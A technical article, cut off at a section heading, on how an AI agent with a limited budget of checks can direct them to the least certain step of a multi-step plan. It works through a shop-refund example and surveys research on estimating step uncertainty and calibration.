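# Directing an AI agent's checks to the least certain step of its plan

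## A plan with more steps than checks

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to "fix this bug" opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. Definitions vary, but those used by people who build agents tend to overlap. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, with some limit, to work towards a goal. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for those that follow a path fixed by a programmer.

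A step is one decision or action, such as a tool call, an edit, or an inference that later work relies on. A run (papers usually call it a trajectory) is the full sequence of steps and everything they returned. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a run as a chain of actions, observations and states of the environment. In this formalism, the agent has its full log but sees the database behind its tools only through the calls it makes, so it can be wrong about the world even when nothing in the log looks wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may say it has booked a flight, though success depends only on whether the database holds a reservation.

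A check is anything the agent or its operator does to find out whether a step is right, such as running a test, looking up a fact a second time, or having another model review the step. Anthropic sorts the graders that developers use on agents into code, models and people, and the same categories work for checks during a run. Code is fast and cheap, but it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can handle open-ended work, but it costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same step. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

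An agent's budget is the limit on how many checks, tool calls or questions it may use. An agent with a two-hundred-step plan and a budget of ten checks will leave at least a hundred and ninety steps unexamined. The obvious choice is to check the ten steps it is least sure of.

### Refunding the double charges

Anthropic names customer support as one of two fields where agents have shown particular promise, and its guide lists issuing refunds among the things they can do there. Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an agent to refund every customer charged twice in March. The agent first has to decide what "charged twice" means. It could cover two identical payments on the same day, a subscription that renewed early, or an order that the customer really did place twice. Then the agent must export the month's payments, match the duplicates, calculate what the shop owes each customer,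 and send the refunds, which nobody can reverse.

Each step's failure chance is the probability that the step goes wrong given that all the earlier steps went right. The figures below are invented. The last column shows the whole plan's chance of success if the agent could make that one step certain to succeed and left the others as they are.

| Step | Failure chance | Plan succeeds if this step is certain |
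|---|---|---|
| Interpret "charged twice" | 10% | 74% |
| Export the payments | 2% | 68% |
| Match the duplicates | 20% | 83% |
| Compute the amounts | 5% | 70% |
| Send the refunds (irreversible) | 1% | 67% |

Without checks, the plan succeeds only if all five steps succeed, so its chance of success is the product of their chances, 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 66%. About a third of runs fail, even though the least reliable step succeeds 80% of the time.

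Now give the agent one perfect check, which finds any error in a step and puts it right. Wherever the agent spends it, that step's factor in the product becomes 1. Spent on the matching, the check lifts the plan from 66% to 83%. Spent on the interpretation, it gets the plan to 74%, and on the sending it hardly registers. In symbols, if the plan succeeds with probability R and a step has failure chance f, making the step certain raises R to R/(1 − f). The gain is R × f/(1 − f), which always grows with f, so the least certain step always gives the largest gain. (A second check would go to the interpretation and bring the plan to 92%.)

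This is the whole mathematical case for checking the least certain step, and it is correct under its assumptions, but those assumptions are generous. Every check takes the same effort and works perfectly, every failure is equally bad, and the steps fail independently, so repairing one leaves the other four chances unchanged. The calculation also assumes that no later step can correct an earlier failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this last assumption holds, the product is exact for failure chances as defined above, even when steps depend on each other. The result can be badly wrong if someone measures each step's error rate separately and multiplies those rates.

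### How small errors add up

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a long plan is to succeed in the simplest case, where every step succeeds independently with the same probability p and the agent never corrects itself. A plan of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t, so the longest plan an agent can finish with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore also find the formula encouraging, because a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can multiply the length of the work an agent can finish.

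They also ran an experiment using a long task with easy steps that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of its runs within 15 turns. Models that reason before answering lasted far longer (GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn), and newer models should last longer still. These improvements delay failure but don't eliminate it, and people give better agents longer jobs.

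Real agents may not follow the formula closely. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted one set of research-engineering tasks reasonably well, which would mean that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the claim in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis had found that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat independent errors only as a useful null model. The refund arithmetic also seems best treated as a starting point, since it does not yet account for dependence between steps.

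### Checking everything, or only the end

An agent could avoid choosing which steps to check by checking all of them, and for some work this is the right approach. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. A model that errs on 1% of moves will typically fail after about a hundred.

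The system samples answers for each move separately until one answer leads every rival by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For p = 99% and a lead of three, the vote errs about once in a million moves, so a run of a million moves has about a one in three chance of being flawless. A lead of four raises this chance to about 99%. It requires at least four answers per move instead of one, which is a small increase for the gain in reliability.

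The puzzle suits this method, though, because each move is tiny, the steps are already defined, and the model's most common answer is the right one. Interpreting "charged twice" is different. If the model's most natural reading of the phrase differs from the manager's, more votes will only make the model more likely to choose the wrong reading.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of attaching one verifier (a model or program that judges whether a step or result is right) to one output in ordinary agent work. In the worst cases, the verifier multiplied the waiting time by 28.9 and the cost by 53.2. A plan that checks everything adds some overhead of this kind at each step. They also found cases where extra checking made the answers worse, since redundant checks can contradict each other.

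The opposite policy is to let the agent finish, then check only the result. This takes one check, which in principle catches a mistake from any step. It may be enough when the result is easy to judge, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

Checking an agent's work requires somebody to know what a good result looks like. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks the final state (whether the ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through) as well as steps in between, such as whether the agent verified the customer's identity. For the double charges, checking only the final state would be nearly useless, because every refund could show as processed even if a fifth of the money had gone to people the shop had never overcharged. Chen and colleagues see the same problem across the field, with longer tasks offering more ways to satisfy a final check without solving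 the problem.

A failed final check also doesn't show where the mistake is, so the natural response is to run the whole plan again. At a 66% chance of success per attempt, this would take only one and a half runs on average if the manager could undo each run and the attempts were independent. But sent refunds can't be undone, and an agent that misread the instruction the first time may well misread it again. The manager would do much better to check just before the money goes out, but the reviewer would then have a list of names and amounts that they couldn't judge without redoing most of the interpretation and matching.

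*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of both policies for coding agents. Comparing alternatives at every step cost two to four times as much as not checking, while producing three complete runs and picking the best cost 3.5 to 4.2 times as much. Checking only the end is therefore not necessarily cheaper than checking every step, at least when it requires several complete runs.

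### The rule as an argument

That leaves choosing, and the rule "check the least certain step" is the natural way to choose. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The agent can tell which of its steps is least certain.
2. A check is worth most at that step.
3. The check can find the error.
4. Finding the error leads to a better result.

If all four hold, the agent should use its next check on the least certain step. The refund example was built so that they hold. The agent is given a table of failure chances, which a real agent doesn't have, and its check is perfect.

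The problem with premise 1 is that an agent may be most confident where it is wrong. If it never notices that "charged twice" has a second meaning, it will report doubts about the matching but not about the instruction.

Under premise 2, all errors do equal harm and all checks take equal effort. But an agent can repeat a bad export in seconds, while money sent to the wrong accounts may be gone for good, so a payment step with a 1% chance of failure can be more worth checking than an export step with a much higher chance.

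One objection to premise 3 is that a reviewing model that applies the same faulty matching rule to the same export will approve the same false matches. The agent would also have to ask the manager what "charged twice" meant, because no database records that.

As for premise 4, an agent that learns a match is faulty still has to correct it, and the new match may be worse. The agent may also learn of the fault only after the refunds have gone out.

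## What it means for a step to be uncertain

Premise 1 assumes that an agent can tell which of its steps is least certain, but "least certain" can mean several things. An agent may doubt a step because the request was vague, because it lacks a fact, because a tool is unreliable, or because it suspects an earlier mistake. It may also waver between options that would all work, which looks like doubt on some measures but carries no risk. Which step of a plan is least certain can depend on which meaning is used.

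### Where the doubt comes from

Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, which more information wouldn't remove. Lin and colleagues add three sources that come with agents: unreliable tools and environments, error that builds up from earlier steps, and claims that one agent accepts from another. A single agent faces all of these except the last, and they call for different remedies.

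| Source of doubt | In the refund plan | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | "Charged twice" has several readings | Ask the manager |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know how the shop records a cancelled payment | Look it up, or hand the case to someone who knows |
| Unreliable tools | The export may have dropped some rows | Export again, or compare with another source |
| Earlier error | The matching relies on an incomplete export | Go back and redo the export |

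An agent that knows only that it is 70% sure of the matching can't tell whether to export the payments again or ask the manager. Another export won't reveal what the manager meant, and the manager probably can't say whether the export dropped rows. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent state both its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request at each step, as two separate numbers. A shopping agent may have low confidence because many products look alike, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size or color. It should ask the user only in the second case. Matsnev tested this method on simulated household tasks, half of which had details missing. Averaged over five models, it improved a combined score for asking when necessary, and only then, by 73% over a method with a single confidence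 number.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If the agent has to answer immediately, it can't reduce the ambiguity, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If it can ask a question first, the same uncertainty is epistemic, until it stops asking. The same applies to uncertainty from a noisy tool, which the agent can often query twice. When an agent is choosing a check, asking which of its available actions would remove the doubt seems more useful than classifying the uncertainty. Sometimes none will, because, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, the user may not have the missing information either.

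### Many good options

Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the options. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when the model always picks the same option and highest when all options are equally likely.

Suppose the refund agent is equally likely to send the refunds in any of eight orders, all of them fine. The entropy of that choice is 3 bits. Suppose it also reads "charged twice" the same wrong way 97% of the time, a choice with an entropy of only about 0.2 bits. If the agent checked only the highest-entropy step, it would examine the order of the refunds and miss the misreading.

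Some of this harmless spread comes from wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so some estimators group answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Lin and colleagues point out that actions are harder to group, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. For example, sending a shop's refunds alphabetically or by date has the same result if the shop can cover them all, but if its account runs out of money halfway through, the order determines which customers get refunds.

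Entropy can be summed across steps, and Oh and colleagues use this to define the uncertainty of a whole run. They start with the uncertainty of the request, then add that of each action and each reply from a tool or user, given everything before it. The sum is well defined, but it measures how unpredictable a run is, not how likely it is to fail. They also averaged the entropy of the agent's own output over each run on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Across four combinations of model and domain, a failed run had higher average entropy than a successful one between 47% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

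### Failure chance, given what came before

The rule needs the chance that a step is wrong, and there are two ways to state that chance. The figures in the refund table are conditional on all the earlier steps having gone right. Somebody reading the logs of old runs might more naturally count how often each step's output was wrong, whatever had happened before it. Suppose that any error in the refund plan spoils everything after it. The two sets of figures then look like this:

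| Step | Goes wrong, given that all earlier steps went right | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "charged twice" | 10% | 10% |
| Export the payments | 2% | 12% |
| Match the duplicates | 20% | 29% |
| Compute the amounts | 5% | 33% |
| Send the refunds | 1% | 34% |

Multiplying the success rates in the last column gives the plan a 25% chance of success, but the real figure is 66%. The product is too low because it counts an early mistake again at every later step. The last column also makes sending the refunds look like the least reliable step, but that step almost never goes wrong unless an earlier one has.

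Multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities of success gives the probability that the whole plan succeeds, even when the steps depend on each other, because each one is calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded (the chain rule of probability).

Lin and colleagues use a two-step example to show how far the product of the steps' overall success rates can be from the plan's actual success rate. One toss of a fair coin decides both steps. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, so the plan succeeds half the time. In the second version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second step on tails, so the plan never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so multiplying the overall rates gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for both plans, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

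The conditional chances give the right answer. When both steps need heads, the second step is certain to succeed once the first has, so the plan's chance is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. When they need opposite sides, the second step can't succeed once the first has, and the plan's chance is 1/2 × 0 = 0. For any two steps with overall success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

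p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both rates are one half, the joint probability is (1 + ρ)/4, which rises from 0 to 1/2 as the correlation ρ goes from −1 to 1. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct joint probability only when the correlation is zero.

Even correct conditional probabilities are not enough to predict what a repair would achieve. In the plan where both steps need heads, the gain formula from the refund example implies that making the first step certain would raise the plan's chance of success from 1/2 to 1. That is true if the second step fails only because it gets bad input from the first. But if a corrupted database spoils both steps separately, the second step will fail just as often after the first is repaired, and the plan will still succeed only half the time. The probabilities before the repair are the same in both cases, so an agent would have to know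 why the steps fail together.

### What counts as a successful step

All these figures require somebody to decide whether a step succeeded. One convention counts a step as a success if it met its own goal, and another if the whole plan can still succeed after it.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly takes "charged twice" to include subscriptions that renewed early. It matches the payments on that basis, then adds up the amounts correctly. By the local convention, the computing step succeeded, and it would pass an arithmetic check.

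Under the other convention, a step counts as a success if the plan can still succeed after it. If the manager will review the list before any money goes out, the misreading and the computing step both count as successes. If the manager then misses the problem, the first failure is the sending step, even though it was carried out correctly on the list it received. If nothing later in the plan could catch the mistake, the first failure is the interpretation step, and the computing step also counts as a failure because the plan can no longer succeed. The same step can therefore be labeled differently depending on the rest of the plan.

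Lin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off. Local success is easier to observe during a run, but the overall rates may multiply to the wrong answer, as with the coin. Defining success as leaving the plan able to succeed avoids the coin problem. In the version where the steps need opposite sides, the first step never counts as a success, because the plan is lost whichever way the coin lands. But nobody can directly observe whether a plan can still succeed.

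Researchers estimate a step's chance of leading to the right answer by having a model continue the run several times from that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two labels for the step: the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and whether at least one does. These can differ a lot. If the agent has misread something and would reconsider in one continuation out of ten, the first label will be about 0.1. With eight continuations, the second label will mark the step as a success 57% of the time.

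*SCAN* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that such labels measure the ability of the model writing the continuations, because a strong model may reach the right answer after a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. The method also suits mathematics much better than refunds, where each continuation would send real money unless someone built a simulation.

Work on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, avoids some of these difficulties. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error, because what counts as a "correct" step after that may be unclear. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Once an agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on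 to something unrelated. The faultless arithmetic in the refund example would count as wrong under this rule. Reasonable exploration that led nowhere got a separate neutral label.

Their rule had mixed effects when models did the labeling. Fan and colleagues used models' step labels to help pick the best of eight runs on a set of research questions. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the rule raised the accuracy of the chosen runs to 64.2%, from 50.9% when the model judged each step independently. With the non-reasoning version, the rule lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 49.1%. Their explanation is that the rule helps only if the judge can reliably follow an error through the steps that depend on it.

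For choosing checks, the conditional failure chance avoids much of this dispute. It applies only to runs in which nothing has gone wrong yet, so nobody has to decide how to label correct arithmetic on a wrong list. But a working agent doesn't know whether it is still in such a run. The agent that misread the instruction may correctly estimate a 5% failure chance for its arithmetic, even though its misreading has already made the total certain to be wrong.

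### How strongly real steps are linked

Lin and colleagues measured the links between steps in two experiments. In the first, the model Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions from either a set of school mathematics problems or a trivia quiz. It answered each chain in either one shared conversation or four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of question source and conversation format. Errors were essentially uncorrelated in three of the four combinations. The exception was mathematics in a shared conversation, where the correlation was 0.089, barely distinguishable from zero. Weak links are expected here, since no question used the answer to an earlier one.

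In this experiment, trusting the model's stated confidence caused a much larger error than ignoring the links between steps. For mathematics in a shared conversation, the model got all four answers right in 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual success rates gave 37%, while multiplying the confidence it stated for each answer gave 84% on average.

The second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects, and where later steps do depend on earlier ones. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, played 512 runs of up to 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it didn't increase that number. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates gave a 49% chance of getting the first 20 steps all right, but the real figure was 62%. Over the full 50 steps, the product was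 14% and the real figure 27%. Errors clustered in the same runs, so more runs had no errors than if errors had been independent.

Hard games could cause such clustering even if no step affected another. The model played each of the 134 games several times, so Lin and colleagues could compare runs of the same game. In these comparisons, a step's success still correlated positively with having no earlier failures in the run, but the size of the correlation depended heavily on how success was labelled. It was 0.035 under the lenient label above, 0.178 if a step only had to be an action the environment allowed, and 0.395 if it had to make strict progress. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations under the same three labels were 0.021 (indistinguishable from zero), 0.267 and 0.265.

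The models were small and ran in one simulated environment, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to stronger agents. The direction of the effect seems more likely to hold wherever later steps build on earlier ones. The effect also means that a long plan can look worse than it is when judged by the overall success rates of its individual steps, even if those rates are accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

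Suppose now that an agent gives each step a score for its chance of success. The score can be good in two separate ways.

An agent's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its steps succeed. Among steps that the agent gives an 80% chance of success, 80% should succeed, and likewise for every other score p that it uses: Pr(success | score = p) = p. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping steps into bins by score and averaging the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of steps in the bin.

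Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, which, ignoring ties, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would leave the AUROC unchanged.

Calibration and the ability to rank steps by their risk of failure are separate properties, and a score can have either one without the other. If 90% of all steps succeed, an agent that reports 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives no information about which steps will fail. Lin and colleagues got nearly this result on ALFWorld when they fitted a correction to calibrate Llama's stated chance of completing the task. The original score had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in runs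 that went on to fail. The correction made the score almost constant. Its calibration error fell below 0.001, but its AUROC rose only to 0.498, no better than chance. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports the opposite case in models tested on questions about medical images. One method was among the best at ranking answers for 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated for several of them.

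Calibrated scores for each step also don't guarantee a calibrated score for the plan. In the coin example, a score of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the scores gives the wrong probability for the plan.

If all checks use the same resources and the agent has a fixed number of them, it only needs to rank the steps correctly by uncertainty to choose the least certain ones. Suppose the refund agent estimates every chance of failure at half its true value, giving 10% for the matching and 5% for the interpretation. It will still check the matching first and the interpretation second, as it would with the true figures.

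A score still has to rank the steps within a single plan correctly, and an AUROC computed over many tasks may not show whether it does. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and discriminates well across all the questions, but it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question because both get the same score. Of the four real scores the paper compared, the best calibrated was barely better than chance at that choice, at 52.2%, while the highest result was 62.3%. The paper studied whole answers, but the same problem would arise with steps if a score mostly reflected how hard the plan was.

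Calibration becomes necessary when the agent has to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a correct set of refunds is worth $100 to the shop and a perfect check of the matching costs $10. With the true failure chances, the check raises the plan's chance of success by 16.6 percentage points, which is worth $16.60, so the agent should pay for it. If the agent's estimates were all half the true chances, it would still rank the steps correctly, but it would calculate a gain of only 9.1 points, worth $9.10, and send the refunds without checking the matching, the step most likely to be wrong.

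## How an agent can estimate the uncertainty of each step

A real agent has to estimate the chance that each step will fail. Researchers have tried estimating this from four main sources: the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes, the agreement between several attempts at the same action, the model's stated confidence, and the activity inside its network.

| Estimate | Access needed | Extra cost |
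|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token it wrote | Almost none |
| Agreement among resampled actions | The ability to run the model again from the same point | Several generations per step, or several whole runs |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One line per step, or one reading of the log |
| Probe on internal states | The model's internal activity, plus labeled steps for training | Little per step, but each model needs its own probe |

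Most studies of these scores test whether they predict that a run will fail. To direct a check, an agent needs to know which step will fail, and a score that mostly reflects how hard the plan is can predict failed runs without helping to locate the failing step.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a step of L tokens, where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token given everything before it, a common uncertainty score is

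U = −(1/L) Σ log pⱼ.

The score is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. Dividing by L keeps long steps from looking uncertain just because they are long. Many papers turn the score into a confidence between 0 and 1 by taking e^(−U), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Neither number requires another call to the model, but some closed models don't provide the token probabilities.

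This average can mislead when the step is an action. Suppose the refund agent writes a 20-token database query. Nineteen of the tokens are fixed syntax, each with a probability of 99%. The other token determines whether two payments must fall on the same day or in the same week to count as duplicates, and its probability is 50%. The geometric mean is still about 0.96. A 20-token message to a customer, with each token at 80%, scores only 0.80, although most of the alternative tokens would have changed only the wording. An agent that checks the step with the lowest score would therefore check the message and not the query.

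*Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) objects to such averages because a single step may combine planning, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, which carry different risks, and proposes scoring these parts separately. Tool replies are also hard to score because the model didn't write them, so they have no token probabilities. A wrong call made with high confidence can also return misleading data that makes the next step look more certain than it should.

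Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested scores of this kind on five models, using a function-calling benchmark and the airline, retail and telecom conversations of τ²-bench. They scored only the tokens of each action, then combined the steps into one score per run by taking the first, the last, the mean or the minimum. The minimum is closest to the rule discussed here because it judges a run by its least certain step. With the length-normalized score above, the minimum gave GPT-4o mini an AUROC of 0.72 on retail but only 0.24 on telecom, where failed runs tended to score higher than successful ones. The telecom figure is imprecise because only 12 of those runs succeeded. Of 240 combinations of token score, model and dataset, 91 did worse than chance, although the difference was statistically clear in only 21.

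### Agreement among resampled actions

A model can also sample the same decision several times and use the share of samples that agree as its confidence. This method does not need token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan tested it on single decisions by keeping the logs of GPT-4o mini's airline conversations fixed and resampling only the next action. The resulting scores predicted whether a run would succeed only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

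Repeating the whole task worked better. They ran each task three more times and compared the runs in several ways, such as dividing the number of tools two runs shared by the number that either had used. When they afterwards picked the best comparison of actions for each model and dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.705, against 0.691 for the best self-assessments and 0.628 for the best token scores. But comparing tool names ignores the tools' arguments, so refunds of $10 and $1,000 would count as agreement.

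They therefore also had another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. This gave an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks and 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on telecom. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs, and two runs that fail in the same way also count as reaching the same outcome.

Repetition has other drawbacks. Lin and colleagues point out that sampling each of T steps k times requires about k × T generations, and that repeating a run that sends messages or deletes files changes the environment. The refund agent could safely draft its payment list five times, but not send the refunds five times. Agreement between whole runs also produces only one number for the run, so the agent can't tell from it which step to check.

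### Combining the scores of many steps

Some methods try to improve on simple averages by taking account of how steps affect each other. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, weight each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation at the time. If step i has uncertainty Uᵢ and weight Wᵢ, the uncertainty of a run of N steps is

U_agent = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

Because the formula squares its terms, a single uncertain step raises the result more than it would raise an ordinary average. For example, if five steps each have a weight of 1, and four have an uncertainty of 0.1 while one has 0.5, the mean uncertainty is 0.18 but the formula gives 0.24. Doubling the uncertain step's weight raises the result to 0.46.

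The weights come from two measures of distance between texts. One compares the original question with everything the agent has thought, done and seen so far, as a sign of drift. The other compares an action with its result. If the refund agent asked for March payments and received something unrelated, that distance should be large. The simplest version adds the two distances to get the weight. The preferred version passes them to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that uses observable data to infer a state that can't be observed directly. The model learns from labeled examples to infer whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

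The step uncertainties are token scores like the one above (the paper prints the formula without its minus sign). The formula multiplies each score by its weight, so a step that the agent takes with complete confidence adds nothing, however far off track the agent is. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions that agents could research online, and reported that it improved AUROC by up to 20% over existing methods.

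Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that belongs to a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For a task x and two decisions Y₁ and Y₂, the uncertainty of the later decision is

H(Y₂ | x) = H(Y₂ | Y₁, x) + I(Y₁; Y₂ | x).

H is entropy. The conditional entropy on the right is the step's own ("intrinsic") uncertainty, which remains after the earlier decision is settled. The last term, mutual information, is the inherited ("extrinsic") uncertainty, the amount by which settling Y₁ reduces the uncertainty about Y₂.

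Suppose the refund agent is equally likely to choose either of two readings of "charged twice", and each reading leads to exactly one matching rule. Before the agent starts, the interpretation and the matching rule each have one bit of uncertainty. The interpretation's bit is intrinsic, but the matching rule's bit is all inherited, because choosing a reading settles the rule. If the agent ranked the two steps by total uncertainty, they would tie. Ranking them by intrinsic uncertainty would correctly send the check to the interpretation. Intrinsic uncertainty is also closer to the failure chances in the refund table, which take the earlier steps as given.

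Calculating exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier steps would require exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, continues with one of them, and uses the spread of the alternatives to estimate how much uncertainty the next step inherits. It assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine the environment's replies, so it doesn't cover cases such as an export that randomly drops rows. Duan and colleagues reported gains of 2.3% to 11% in AUROC over existing scores on operating-system tasks and multi-step questions.

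In 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan tried SAUP-style weighting on their τ²-bench runs, which covered 15 settings (five models in three domains). The hidden Markov weights beat equal weights in the same formula in 7 of the 15. The two had nearly identical average AUROCs (0.427 and 0.426), both worse than chance. The best weighting of any kind averaged 0.434, while the probability of the agent's last action alone averaged 0.53. Picking the best simple score for each setting after seeing the results gave 0.62, and none of the weighted versions beat it.

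Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP rather than reproducing it exactly. The original also scores the agent's written thoughts and learns its weights from labeled examples, but the τ²-bench logs had neither separate thoughts nor labels for the agent's situation. The researchers say their results are not evidence for or against the original method, and they didn't re-run UProp. The original gains may well be real for question answering, but someone building a customer-service agent has little reason to expect the same gains without testing.

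### Asking the agent how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model, either by having it state a probability or by asking whether the work is correct and reading the probability it gives to the token "True". Bouchard and Chauhan tested the second version on five models and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 on the function-calling benchmark, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline tasks.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied stated confidence before, during and after a task. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. Separate agents built on the same model as the one attempting the task estimated its chance of success. One agent read the problem and the code before work began but could not run anything. Another looked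 at the unfinished run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth did the same but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
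| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after hunting for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but predicted 99% before it started and 77% when it reviewed its finished patches. A model that solved more tasks would close much of this gap without getting better at judging its own work, since a prediction of 99% is accurate for a model that nearly always succeeds. Solving more tasks wouldn't improve the AUROC figures in the same way, and most of them are close to chance.

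Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews did, even though the agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences for a single model was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent asked to add a dark-mode policy to a web browser estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting in the browser's engine. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

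Hunting for bugs produced the best calibration for all three models. Compared with ordinary reviews, it reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. GPT's improvement seems to have come only from lower estimates overall, since they fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary reviews worked far better, with an error of 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the patches that failed, as a useful review should, but these differences could have been due to chance.

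The estimates made during the work are the most relevant to choosing which step to check. Confidence usually fell as a run went on. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But confidence fell in both successful and failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. The drop mostly reflected how far the run had got, though an operator might mistake it for a warning about the latest steps.

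### Comparing stated confidence with the step number

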